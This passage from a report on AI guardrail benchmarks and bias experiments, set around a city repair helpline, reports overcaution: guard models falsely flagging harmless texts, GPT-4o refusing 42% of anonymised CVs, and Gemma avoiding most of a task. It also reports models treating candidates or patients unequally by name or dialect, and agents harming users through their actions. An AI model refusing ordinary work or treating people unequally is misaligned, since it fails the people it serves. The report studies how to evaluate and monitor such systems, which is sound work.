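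Incidents are hard to learn from because organisations have little incentive to report them, and existing databases use different criteria and rely heavily on news coverage. The experts also left basic questions open, including who should monitor, how often, and how to divide the work between machines and people. NIST AI 800-4 documents their views and does not test remedies, so it is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of what works. Its literature search ended in June 2025, before either of the drift methods above appeared.

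### Legal duties to monitor

The EU's AI Act has the most extensive monitoring duties, but they do not apply yet. Providers of high-risk systems will have to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. Deployers will have to monitor the systems in operation and keep the logs they control for at least six months. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and access to essential public services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A European city would need legal advice on whether its repair ranking is a listed use.

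In the United States, a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to carry out continuous monitoring, according to Rao and colleagues. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Colorado replaced its broad AI law before it took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers automated systems used in consequential decisions. It drops the annual impact assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It also removes the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

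## Benchmark tests of guardrails

People usually compare guard models on published benchmarks before installing one. Testers collect texts already labeled harmful or harmless, run each guard on all of them, and compare its classifications with the labels. This gives the same kinds of counts and measures as the helpline's table of 1,000 drafts.

A guard's F1 score depends partly on the share of harmful texts in the test set. The check in that table, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, had an F1 of 0.38 because only 2% of the drafts were harmful. On a test set that was half harmful, the same check would score 0.86. A check that flagged every text in that set would have perfect recall and an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than many real guards score.

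### A comparison of 14 open guard models

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 models that anyone can download, with 110 million to 20 billion parameters. It used 79,331 texts from four public collections, limited to eight categories: violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, self-harm, profanity, threats and health misinformation.

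| Collection | Harmful | Harmless | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31,583 | 35,938 | Scores from Perspective, an automatic toxicity classifier |
| BeaverTails | 11,553 | 0 | Human annotators |
| StrongREJECT | 154 | 0 | All harmful by design |
| HarmBench | 103 | 0 | All harmful by design |

The guards differed enormously in recall. The table also gives recall separately for the two large collections.

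| Guard | Parameters | Recall | Recall on RealToxicityPrompts | Recall on BeaverTails | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 84% | 80% | 95% | 69% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 77% | 73% | 88% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 74% | 67% | 93% | 73% |
| MD-Judge | 7 billion | 71% | 62% | 94% | 73% |
| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 69% | 62% | 86% | 77% |
| DynaGuard | 8 billion | 67% | 59% | 85% | 77% |
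| DuoGuard | 0.5 billion | 64% | 56% | 83% | 76% |
| EthicalEye | 0.27 billion | 60% | 71% | 31% | 67% |
| PoliteGuard | 0.11 billion | 59% | 61% | 52% | 57% |
| GuardReasoner | 3 billion | 51% | 40% | 82% | 74% |
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 45% | 38% | 65% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33% | 22% | 63% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 25% | 20% | 36% | 81% |
| MetaHateBERT | 0.11 billion | 16% | 18% | 10% | 65% |

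Threats were the hardest category, with an average recall of 43%, and self-harm was the easiest, with 78%. Larger models were not reliably better. The correlation between recall and the logarithm of model size was 0.21, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.48). With only 14 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to be significant, so a moderate benefit of size could have gone undetected.

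Harsh and colleagues rank the guards by recall because they consider a miss more dangerous than a false alarm. They conclude that Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are dangerously conservative. But a program that flagged every text would have ranked first, and its F1 of 0.71 would have been higher than those of eight of the 14 guards.

### What the labels measured

RealToxicityPrompts supplied 73% of the harmful texts. Harsh and colleagues labelled its texts automatically, counting a text as harmful if its highest Perspective score exceeded 0.5. For most of the harmful texts, recall therefore measures agreement with Perspective, which is itself a classifier. The Perspective scores were averaged over a prompt and its continuation, but the paper describes its tests as covering prompts only, so some guards may have been marked wrong because of text that was not in their input.

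Much of the gap between guards probably comes from different policies. This benchmark counts profanity as harmful. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, which has a category for profanity, caught 85% of the profane texts, while Llama Guard, which has no such category among its 14 hazards, caught 12%. On HarmBench, which consists of plainly dangerous requests, Llama Guard caught 92% and gpt-oss-safeguard 81%. These two guards' low overall scores would matter to a children's forum that bans swearing, but are weak evidence about how either would treat advice to disable an alarm. The score for gpt-oss-safeguard also depends on the policies that Harsh and colleagues wrote for it.

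The ranking of categories has a similar weakness. All 173 self-harm texts came from BeaverTails, where most guards did well, and most of the threats came from RealToxicityPrompts, where most guards did badly. The guards may have done better on self-harm because it is easier to recognise than a threat, or because BeaverTails is an easier collection.

Qwen Guard's first place depends on counting its third label, "controversial", as unsafe, as Harsh and colleagues did. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen Guard would have come tenth, with recall falling from 84.0% to 46.8% and precision rising from 69% to 89%. The false-positive rate, calculated from these figures, would have dropped from 46% to about 7%. Changing how this label is counted alters the guard's behaviour more than switching to several of its rivals would.

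### From test scores to flags in use

Qwen Guard wrongly flagged 46% of the benchmark's harmless texts, a very high false-positive rate. The paper doesn't state this rate directly, but its chart of errors shows that harmless texts made up 45.3% of the benchmark and that wrongly flagged harmless texts made up 20.9% of it (20.9 / 45.3 = 46%).

Suppose this rate held on a service where 1% of messages are harmful. Of 10,000 messages, 100 would be harmful and the guard would catch 84. It would also flag 46% of the 9,900 harmless ones, or 4,554. Precision would be

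84 / (84 + 4,554) = 1.8%

so fewer than 2 flags in 100 would be right. The benchmark's precision of 69% came from a set in which more than half the texts were harmful.

The guard would perform better on live traffic, because most harmless messages there are easier to classify. All the harmless texts in the benchmark came from RealToxicityPrompts, and 79% of them had a Perspective score between 0.3 and 0.5, close to the cut-off. Harsh and colleagues repeated their analysis with other cut-offs, and their results imply that Qwen Guard wrongly flagged about 25% of the texts scoring 0.3 or less. Even those texts are more unusual than an ordinary message, such as a question about when rent is due.

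Other test sets give much lower rates. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 11 of 805 ordinary harmless instructions, or 1.4%. The comparison of 14 guards gives two false-positive rates for Llama Guard, 11% in the table of scores and 27% in the chart of errors, although the table and chart agree for Qwen Guard. In *PGuard* (2026), a family of guards blocked 4% to 5% of harmless text queries in real traffic and 6% to 15% of those among borderline test prompts.

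The next table keeps recall at 84% and the base rate at 1%, and changes only the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms in 10,000 messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 46% | 4,554 | 1.8% |
| 25% | 2,475 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 495 | 15% |
| 1.4% | 139 | 38% |

Recall could also change, probably for the worse, because the helpline's most dangerous replies are polite and sound helpful, unlike almost anything in a collection of toxic web text.

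### Tests of over-refusal

Some test sets include harmless texts chosen because they look harmful. The best known, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts containing words such as "kill", as in killing a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A guard that reacts to single words does badly on it.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) shows this reaction to words directly, using harmless prompts that contain one, two or three suspicious terms. IBM's Granite guard wrongly flagged 2 of 113 prompts with one such term and 12 of 113 with three. Qwen3Guard's count rose from zero to four, and WildGuard's from one to three. The counts are small, but they rose for all three guards. A tenant who asks how to kill mould, shoot expanding foam into a gap and get rid of a dead rat would be more likely to be refused than one who asks only about the mould.

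Whether a guard is strict or lenient depends on the policy and texts used to test it. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guards on prompts, models' written reasoning and final responses, and found that the ShieldGemma models blocked safe content much more often than they missed unsafe content. In the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, ShieldGemma had the highest precision but missed 55% of the harmful texts.

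In June 2026, Artificial Analysis tested guards for missed harmful prompts, over-refusal and delay, in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of the guards. Each guard classified 7,232 prompts: 5,083 from ToxicChat, which contains real questions to a public chatbot, 1,699 from WildGuardTest and 450 from XSTest. No guard was best on every measure, and those that caught more harmful prompts tended to block more harmless ones. Artificial Analysis recommends using delay and cost mainly to choose between guards that are already accurate enough.

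The headline score averages the F1 from the three sets with equal weight, so one XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as one from ToxicChat. F1 also depends on how common harmful prompts are in each set. About 7% of ToxicChat prompts are toxic and 44% of XSTest prompts are unsafe, so a check with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would score 0.65 on ToxicChat and 0.86 on XSTest. For a deployer, the separate charts of recall and specificity are more useful than the average. The delays were measured on a server handling one request at a time, so checks would take longer on a busy evening at the helpline. The test covered only users' prompts, but the helpline's worst failure is a harmful reply to an innocent message.

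### General models against guard models

A general-purpose model with a short instruction can also act as a guard. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general models and four guard models on the same items, about 200 from each of seven benchmarks, half of them harmful. Among the general models, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B wrongly flagged 10% and missed 54%.

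All four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general models' average of 33%. Llama 3.1 raises that average considerably, and the other five general models average about 22%. Two of the guard models missed many harmful items: 35% for Llama Guard 3 and 50% for ShieldGemma. The general models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better. GPT-5.4 mini, which Hu included for reference, wrongly flagged 10% and missed 19%.

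Some of these differences depend on the form of the question. The models answered (A) to flag an item and (B) to let it pass. When Hu swapped the letters for four models on three benchmarks, four of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, all involving OLMo or Gemma 2, switched from mostly false alarms to mostly misses or the reverse.

Hu also calculates which model would be cheapest in use:

cost per message = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

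Here π is the base rate and λ is the number of false alarms that count as much as one miss. With equal weights (λ = 1), OLMo has the lowest weighted error rate of the models when at most 5% of messages are harmful. This calculation leaves out the option of having no check, which the table adds for a base rate of 1%.

| | False alarms | Misses | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
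| No check | 0% | 100% | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.19 | 0.27 |

If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, the operator would do best to switch the check off. Either model is worth using only if a miss is at least as bad as about 20 false alarms, a ratio that is easier to defend for messages about gas than for messages about rent. If live traffic were easier to classify, there would be fewer false alarms and the break-even ratio would be lower.

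### Whether reasoning helps

Guards that write out their reasoning are slower, so they need to be more accurate to justify the wait. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained the same small language model twice on 127,465 labelled conversations, once to reason before giving a verdict and once to give only the verdict. Both versions had an average F1 of 81.4%. When Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning again for the same text, the verdict changed on only about 5% of texts, which suggests that the verdict was usually determined before the reasoning began.

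The difference was larger when Na set the thresholds to flag only 1% of harmless texts. LeanGuard, a small classifier that doesn't reason, caught 44.8% of the harmful texts, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. At those rates, if 240 of the helpline's drafts in a year were harmful, LeanGuard would stop about 108 and the reasoning guard about 24. The reasoning guard probably caught fewer because its scores bunch near 0 and 1, as Ovalle and colleagues noticed in other reasoning guards. However, the two guards also differ in architecture, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to reasoning.

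Reasoning guards don't always raise more false alarms. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents Arbiter, a guard that wrongly flagged only 4.8% of the safe prompts in XSTest and had a higher F1 than every guard in its comparison. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a later system that had a lower false-positive rate than Arbiter without writing out its reasoning. Na expects written reasoning to help where a verdict takes several steps, as with rules that have exceptions, but most public benchmarks contain few such cases. A fast classifier is the better starting point for the helpline's short, separate rules.

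### Specialised domains

General benchmarks are a poor test of how guardrails handle professional rules. For *GUARDSET-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law, education and human resources. They then used language models to write over 100,000 texts, both ones that broke each rule and harmless ones on the same topic.

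The 19 guardrails' results varied widely from field to field. The smaller Granite Guardian had an F1 of 0.90 in finance but 0.64 on computer code, where no guardrail scored higher. A program that flagged everything would get 0.67 on a balanced set. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety scored 0.20 on social-media messages and zero in finance. Most of the guardrails had more misses than false alarms. On social media, average precision was 70% and average recall was 48%.

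Kang and colleagues also conclude that small guards can beat large ones, partly because the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version, 0.49 against 0.42. But the small model's scores imply a precision of 48% to 50% in every field, which is about what random flagging would achieve, since about half the texts were harmful. The larger version had the lower F1 because it flagged less, and on a balanced set frequent flagging raises F1 even when it is random.

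A newer version of a guard can be worse at particular tasks. On rules taken from Instagram, average F1 rose from 0.29 for the first Llama Guard to 0.61 for the fourth, but the score for hate speech fell from 0.78 to 0.73 between the third and the fourth. Guards tended to do better on whole conversations than on single statements, by more than five points of F1 on average in the two fields where Kang and colleagues compared them. This is a reason to show the helpline's guard the tenant's earlier messages as well as the latest one. Accuracy falls, often sharply, when people try to evade a check.

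### Guardrails in two languages

Most of these tests are in English. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, an experiment published by Mozilla.ai, used 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officers who interview them might ask, each in English and in Farsi. Three language models each answered all 60. Three guardrails then each evaluated every answer twice, once with a policy in English and once with the same policy in Farsi.

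Changing the policy's language changed the guardrails' results for some answers, although it should have made no difference. Scores from a guardrail called Glider moved by at least two points on a five-point scale for 36% to 53% of answers, depending on which model had written them. A pass-or-fail guardrail built on GPT-5 nano changed its verdict on 10% to 21%. In the most lopsided case, it failed 11 of 30 English answers from Mistral Small under the English policy and three under the Farsi policy, while the human rater failed none.

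FlowJudge, the third guardrail, rarely changed its score by two points, but this may only be because it scored everything leniently. It rated Mistral Small's Farsi answers 1.2 points higher than the human rater did, and its English answers 0.4 points higher. The guardrails also made up reasons, more often when Farsi was involved. Glider criticised one answer for misusing names that did not appear in it.

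The sample is small, and one person supplied all the human scores. Glider and FlowJudge ran only once, so randomness may account for some of the changes. Still, the city could copy the test inexpensively by translating the policy into Somali, judging the same replies under both versions and counting the verdicts that differ. The experiment also includes a harm that a general policy would miss. Advice to contact one's embassy is harmless for most people, but following it may expose a political refugee to persecution.

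### Records of agents' actions

An AI agent can do harm without writing a harmful sentence, for example by deleting files or sending a message to the wrong person. *ATBench* (2026) tests whether a guard can recognise such harm from a record of the user's request, the agent's actions and the results. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (Yang, Li and colleagues, April 2026) added two sets of records, one for the general-purpose agent OpenClaw and one for OpenAI's coding agent Codex.

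| Model | Recall, OpenClaw records | Recall, Codex records |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 18% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 60% | 34% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B (general model) | 88% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (general model) | 84% | 99% |
| AgentDoG 4B | 93% | 92% |

Qwen3Guard ranked first on toxic text but last here, while Llama Guard 4 ranked higher here than on toxic text. Llama 3.1's 99% score doesn't show that it can tell harmful records from safe ones, because its other scores imply that it also flagged about nine in ten of the safe records.

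The comparison favours some models. The general models received instructions written for judging agents, while the guards mostly used their own templates, designed for conversations. AgentDoG comes from the same research group as the benchmark. According to *AgentDoG* (2026), its developers kept the original ATBench out of its training data but produced both with the same process, so the model may do less well on records from other sources. Even so, the gap between the conversation guards and the large general model is too wide for the city to assume that a guard for replies can also supervise actions.

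These tests also let the guardrail read the completed record before judging it. *StepGuard* (2026) explains that ATBench works this way. A guardrail on the helpline would have to decide before the software closed the repair job, without knowing what would happen next.

### Agreement with experts

Another kind of test measures whether a control brings a system's decisions closer to those of experts. In *Do Your Guardrails Even Guard?*, Das Antar, Huan and Banovic (2025) tested GPT-4o this way on two tasks: rating 4,870 résumés as high or low quality, and predicting which of several thousand defendants would reoffend. Their guardrails were sentences in the system prompt, such as a list of features that good résumés share or an instruction to ignore the applicant's name, with no separate check of the output.

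For the résumés, F1 against professional evaluators' ratings was 0.65 without the added instructions, 0.68 with the best fixed combination of them, and 0.71 when a combination was chosen at random for each résumé by the researchers' method, using probabilities learned from the data. For reoffending, the corresponding scores, measured against what defendants actually did, were 0.62, 0.63 and 0.66. Half the résumés were of high quality, so a program that rated every résumé as high quality would have scored 0.67.

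Instructions to ignore names, gender and ethnicity made little difference for résumés and sometimes lowered agreement in the reoffending task. Combining instructions that worked well separately could also make the results worse. The method learns its odds by comparing the overall share of each verdict with the experts' share, so a set of instructions that gave the right number of "high" ratings to the wrong people would look perfect at that stage. Only the later F1 scores would reveal the problem.

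The approach suits the helpline's urgency ranking better than its replies. Experienced housing officers could score a few hundred old requests from 1 to 5, and the city could test whether each sentence in the system prompt moves the model's scores closer to the officers' scores.

### Choosing a guard from benchmark results

Benchmarks can show whether one guard does better than another on the same texts under the same policy. These results are enough to draw up a shortlist if the benchmark's policy resembles the deployer's own. The helpline could exclude guards that do badly on health misinformation, the category closest to its battery advice. In the comparison of 14 guards, recall in that category ranged from 6% to 86%.

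To make its final choice, the city needs to test the guards on its own drafts, labelled under its own policy. It would need about 500 harmful drafts for each guard to tell a recall of 84% from one of 77% with the usual 80% power, or fewer if both guards judged the same drafts. A new helpline won't have that many, so officers would have to write some, and the city should treat small differences between guards as ties.

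No benchmark can measure how much harm a guard prevents in a given product, which depends on three quantities:

harm prevented = harmful drafts × recall on those drafts × share of them that would have led to harm

The number of harmful drafts depends on the main model and its safety training. Karne found that guards and main models tend to miss the same requests, so a guard's recall on those drafts may be far below the published figure. If the model wrote 240 harmful drafts in a year and a guard with a benchmark recall of 84% caught only 40% of them, it would stop 96. No collection of labelled texts can measure how many of those 96 tenants would have taken the battery out, because that depends on the tenants.

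## Experiments on bias in models and in guardrails

Paired tests check whether a system would treat the same person differently under another name, which benchmarks made of labelled texts cannot show. Researchers send the system two inputs that are identical except for a group cue, such as a name or dialect, and compare the results. The outputs of a single pair may differ by chance, but a consistent gap across thousands of pairs suggests that the cue is the cause. The helpline's replay of repair requests under two names is a small test of this kind.

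### From job applications to prompts

The design comes from experiments on human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, some under names common among White Americans and others under names common among Black Americans. Résumés with White names drew 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) later sent about 83,000 applications to large US companies. Distinctively Black names lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points, according to *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026). *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* gives the gap as 1.6 points after adjusting for differences between employers and occupations.

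Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and wrote four pairs of candidates for each, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. For every candidate, each model output a yes or no on whether to offer a telephone interview.

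Only pairs with two different answers reveal a preference. Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate gets a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named candidate does, and n the number of all pairs. The gap is (b − c)/n, and McNemar's test measures whether it could be chance:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, which gives a gap of 2.12 points and a χ² of about 186. Without any preference, χ² would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time.

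The table shows the gaps for five of the models in percentage points. A negative number means that Black or female candidates did better.

| Model | White names' lead over Black names | Men's lead over women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.14 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |

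GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White names or men. Among the later models, Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names most (by 3.01 points) and Claude 3 Haiku favoured women most (by 5.80 points). Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias reversed from one generation of models to the next, perhaps because developers' safety training overcorrected the older pattern. However, the older generation consists of a single model, and the experiment does not test this explanation.

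### Hiring tests with other results

Keita and colleagues found that five models estimated higher salaries, on average, for men than for women. They turned each of 2,484 public résumés into 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked the models to estimate the candidate's salary. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

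These versions differed in wording as well as in name. A woman might be "understanding" and a man "technical", because the researchers wanted to reproduce the way people often describe candidates. They then tested the two influences separately on four models, using 300 résumés. The masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, title and pronouns did so in four. A model asked to estimate a salary may give a lower figure for a woman because it is predicting the pay gap in the real labour market, rather than rating her a weaker candidate, but an employer who used the estimate to set her pay would still treat her worse.

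The newest models in these experiments showed no detectable bias. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 CVs from the same public collection against job descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 100. They added a line to the top of each CV giving either a name or a stated gender, ethnicity or region of origin. Neither model's scores or rankings changed significantly for any group.

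Both models gave inconsistent results, though. When the researchers submitted the unchanged CVs seven times, on average 30% of the candidates on GPT-6 Luna's five-person shortlists dropped out in any one run, compared with 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6 Luna's score for the same CV typically varied by about four points, so a test on 572 CVs would miss a real gap of half a point nearly half the time. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested JEV, a model that chooses between fixed answers without writing any text and gives almost the same score every time. This consistency allowed the researchers to detect much smaller gaps, and they found several, none larger than 0.37 points. GPT-6 Luna's random variation would be a greater risk to an applicant than gaps of that size.

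### Pain treatment

Research on how doctors treat pain shows which biases a medical model might learn. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that doctors in the US treat pain less in patients from racial and ethnic minorities than in White patients. The evidence it reviews on sex is more mixed, but in one group of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid.

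Their own experiment changed only the patient's race and sex, either stating them or implying them through a name. In the first part, four open models assessed six cases of acute pain, such as a broken thigh bone. The second part added 50 cases written by clinicians and extended the test to 17 models in 24 configurations, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the 1,386 comparisons in the second part remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The few differences that remained significant within a single model favoured Black patients.

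This is strong evidence that the models rated pain equally, since every difference was equivalent to zero within one point on a ten-point scale. It is weaker evidence about treatment, because the first part could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions, nearly twice the gap between women and men in the emergency department. Young and Matthews also drafted the six cases with help from Claude, and no clinician reviewed them.

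The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another. A hospital that tested only for bias would miss this difference.

Other medical tests of language models have found that a patient's identity changes many answers. In an earlier study of emergency triage by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of the answers from five commercial models. These figures need a baseline, because answers can differ even when the prompt stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues, whom Young and Matthews cite, reran unchanged prompts on six models and found that 2.5% to 23.7% of paired decisions differed. A change rate also counts changes in both directions, so even a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that either group is at a disadvantage.

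### Why the results differ

Realistic details in a prompt can produce bias that a simpler test does not show. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) first tested models on real IT résumés under different names, with an instruction not to discriminate. Interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by about two percentage points or less in four open models. The study then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap in Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Women also gained an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one.

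The details interacted in ways that were hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's description caused the gap, but deleting them left it about as large. The models' written reasons also did not reveal the bias. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Housing officers who read the reasons given for the helpline's urgency scores could therefore approve a biased ranking.

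The form of the answer also affects the results. Vohra and Ravikiran, in work that Young and Matthews describe, fixed their analysis in advance and tested hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction, but the choice between rating candidates and ranking them had effects as large as the names did. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared two ways of judging the same candidates. When models scored the résumés directly, some racial groups consistently did better. When the models saw only the evaluative sentence from a model-written summary, no group consistently did better, but each candidate's scores varied about twice as much from one name to another.

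Researchers also use different cues to signal the same group. Tonneau and colleagues compared such cues in 14.8 million prompts and found that cues for the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. A name can suggest income, education or citizenship as well as race, so a test with one name per group cannot separate the effect of the group from the effect of the name.

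A finding of no bias therefore applies only to the model, prompt and cue tested. The city would have to test the helpline with the complete prompt that the software builds, including the system prompt, the manual pages and the tenant's record. Repeating the test with several names per community would keep one unusual name from deciding the result.

### Colleges, dialects and other unstated cues

People reveal their background in many ways besides their name. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added a line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). When the prompt included details about Meta, the models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. College also signals prestige and region, but an edit that targeted only the models' representation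 of race reduced the gap, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

Dialect is harder to remove from a text than a line about college, because it appears throughout a person's writing. In the best-known experiment, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compared models' reactions to African American English with their reactions to explicit mentions of race. The models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when a text named the group, but negative ones when only the dialect suggested it. According to the summary of this work in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), the contrast was especially large in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. Keita and colleagues report that the dialect also led models to suggest less prestigious jobs. Training had apparently changed what the models said about the group, but not how they judged people who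 wrote like its members.

Haq and Saldías had two newer open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, write one sentence in response to each of 2,219 short openings about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user gave no profile and wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

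Qwen answered every prompt. Gemma failed to complete 1,743, nearly always because it asked for more information or otherwise avoided the task. It refused outright only 38 times. The next table shows how often Gemma avoided the task in four of the six conditions.

| How the prompt signalled the user's identity | Times Gemma avoided the task | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stated Black identity, standard English | 630 | 28% |
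| No profile, African American English | 116 | 5% |
| No profile, standard English | 95 | 4% |
| No profile, Singlish | 16 | 1% |

Haq and Saldías conclude that users get better service by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it. The counts support this for the stated Black identity, but they don't support the broader claim that dialect makes the model more willing to answer. African American English had slightly more failures than plain standard English. The stated White and Singaporean identities had 848 failures between them, so part of the increase probably comes from adding any profile. Haq and Saldías also used only one invented sentence for each dialect, repeated for every opening, and another sentence in the same dialect might have given a different count.

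The replies also differed slightly in content. Those to prompts in dialect were somewhat more negative about their subjects than those to users with a stated identity. In one example, the model mentioned a politician's "legal trouble" to a user with a stated identity, but a conviction for corruption to a user writing in dialect. The blunter reply may serve the user better, but softening the facts for only some users is still unequal treatment.

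A stated identity can reach a model without the user's knowledge. Some assistants store facts about their users and add them to later prompts, and the helpline adds a tenant's record to every message. Poole-Dayan and colleagues, whose work Haq and Saldías extend, found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B answered less accurately when a short biography described the user as less educated or less fluent in English. A field such as "needs an interpreter" in the tenant's record could therefore make the safety advice worse for someone who needs it to be especially clear.

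### Instructions, missing names and edited activations

The simplest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore the demographic group. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The instructions worked in the simple version of the test, but all the gaps of 6 to 11 points in the realistic version occurred with them in place.

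In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared instructing models to disregard the candidate's name and gender with removing names. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, scored 60 Japanese-format CVs from 1 to 10, each under 12 male and 12 female names. Female names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on average. With the instruction, the advantage was still 0.14 points, a reduction that could easily be chance. The study tried only one wording, but its result agrees with the result from Meta's careers page.

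Replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly the whole effect, because it made the male and female versions identical. The models still gave these identical texts different scores in 17% of cases. GPT-4o also refused to evaluate 42% of the CVs with a placeholder, apparently because the placeholder triggered the model's content safety filter. An employer who introduced this change without testing it would have lost many applications.

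Removing names works in realistic tasks as long as nothing else reveals the group. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which hobbies and references to languages biased the scores of anonymised résumés. The helpline should still leave the tenant's name out of the prompt that ranks repairs, since the model doesn't need it and the software can add it to the job afterwards. The address and the tenant's own words would remain in the prompt, and both may suggest a community.

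A third remedy changes the model's activations, the internal numbers that probes also read. Karvonen and Marks first ran each open model on short invented scenarios that differed only in a person's race or gender. At every layer, they took the difference between the average activations for two groups, such as Black and White people, and scaled it to obtain a direction u. They also calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction. When the model later read a résumé, the software changed each activation v to

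v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

where v · u is the position of v along the direction. If one group averaged 2 and the other 4, b would be 3, and the edit would move every activation to 3 along this direction. Whatever the model represents in other directions stays the same.

In the realistic tests with several company descriptions and hiring rules, the edit always reduced the gap in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than one. It also worked on the college cue, although the researchers had built it from explicit signals such as names. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points in three of the four models, but by 3.7 in the smallest.

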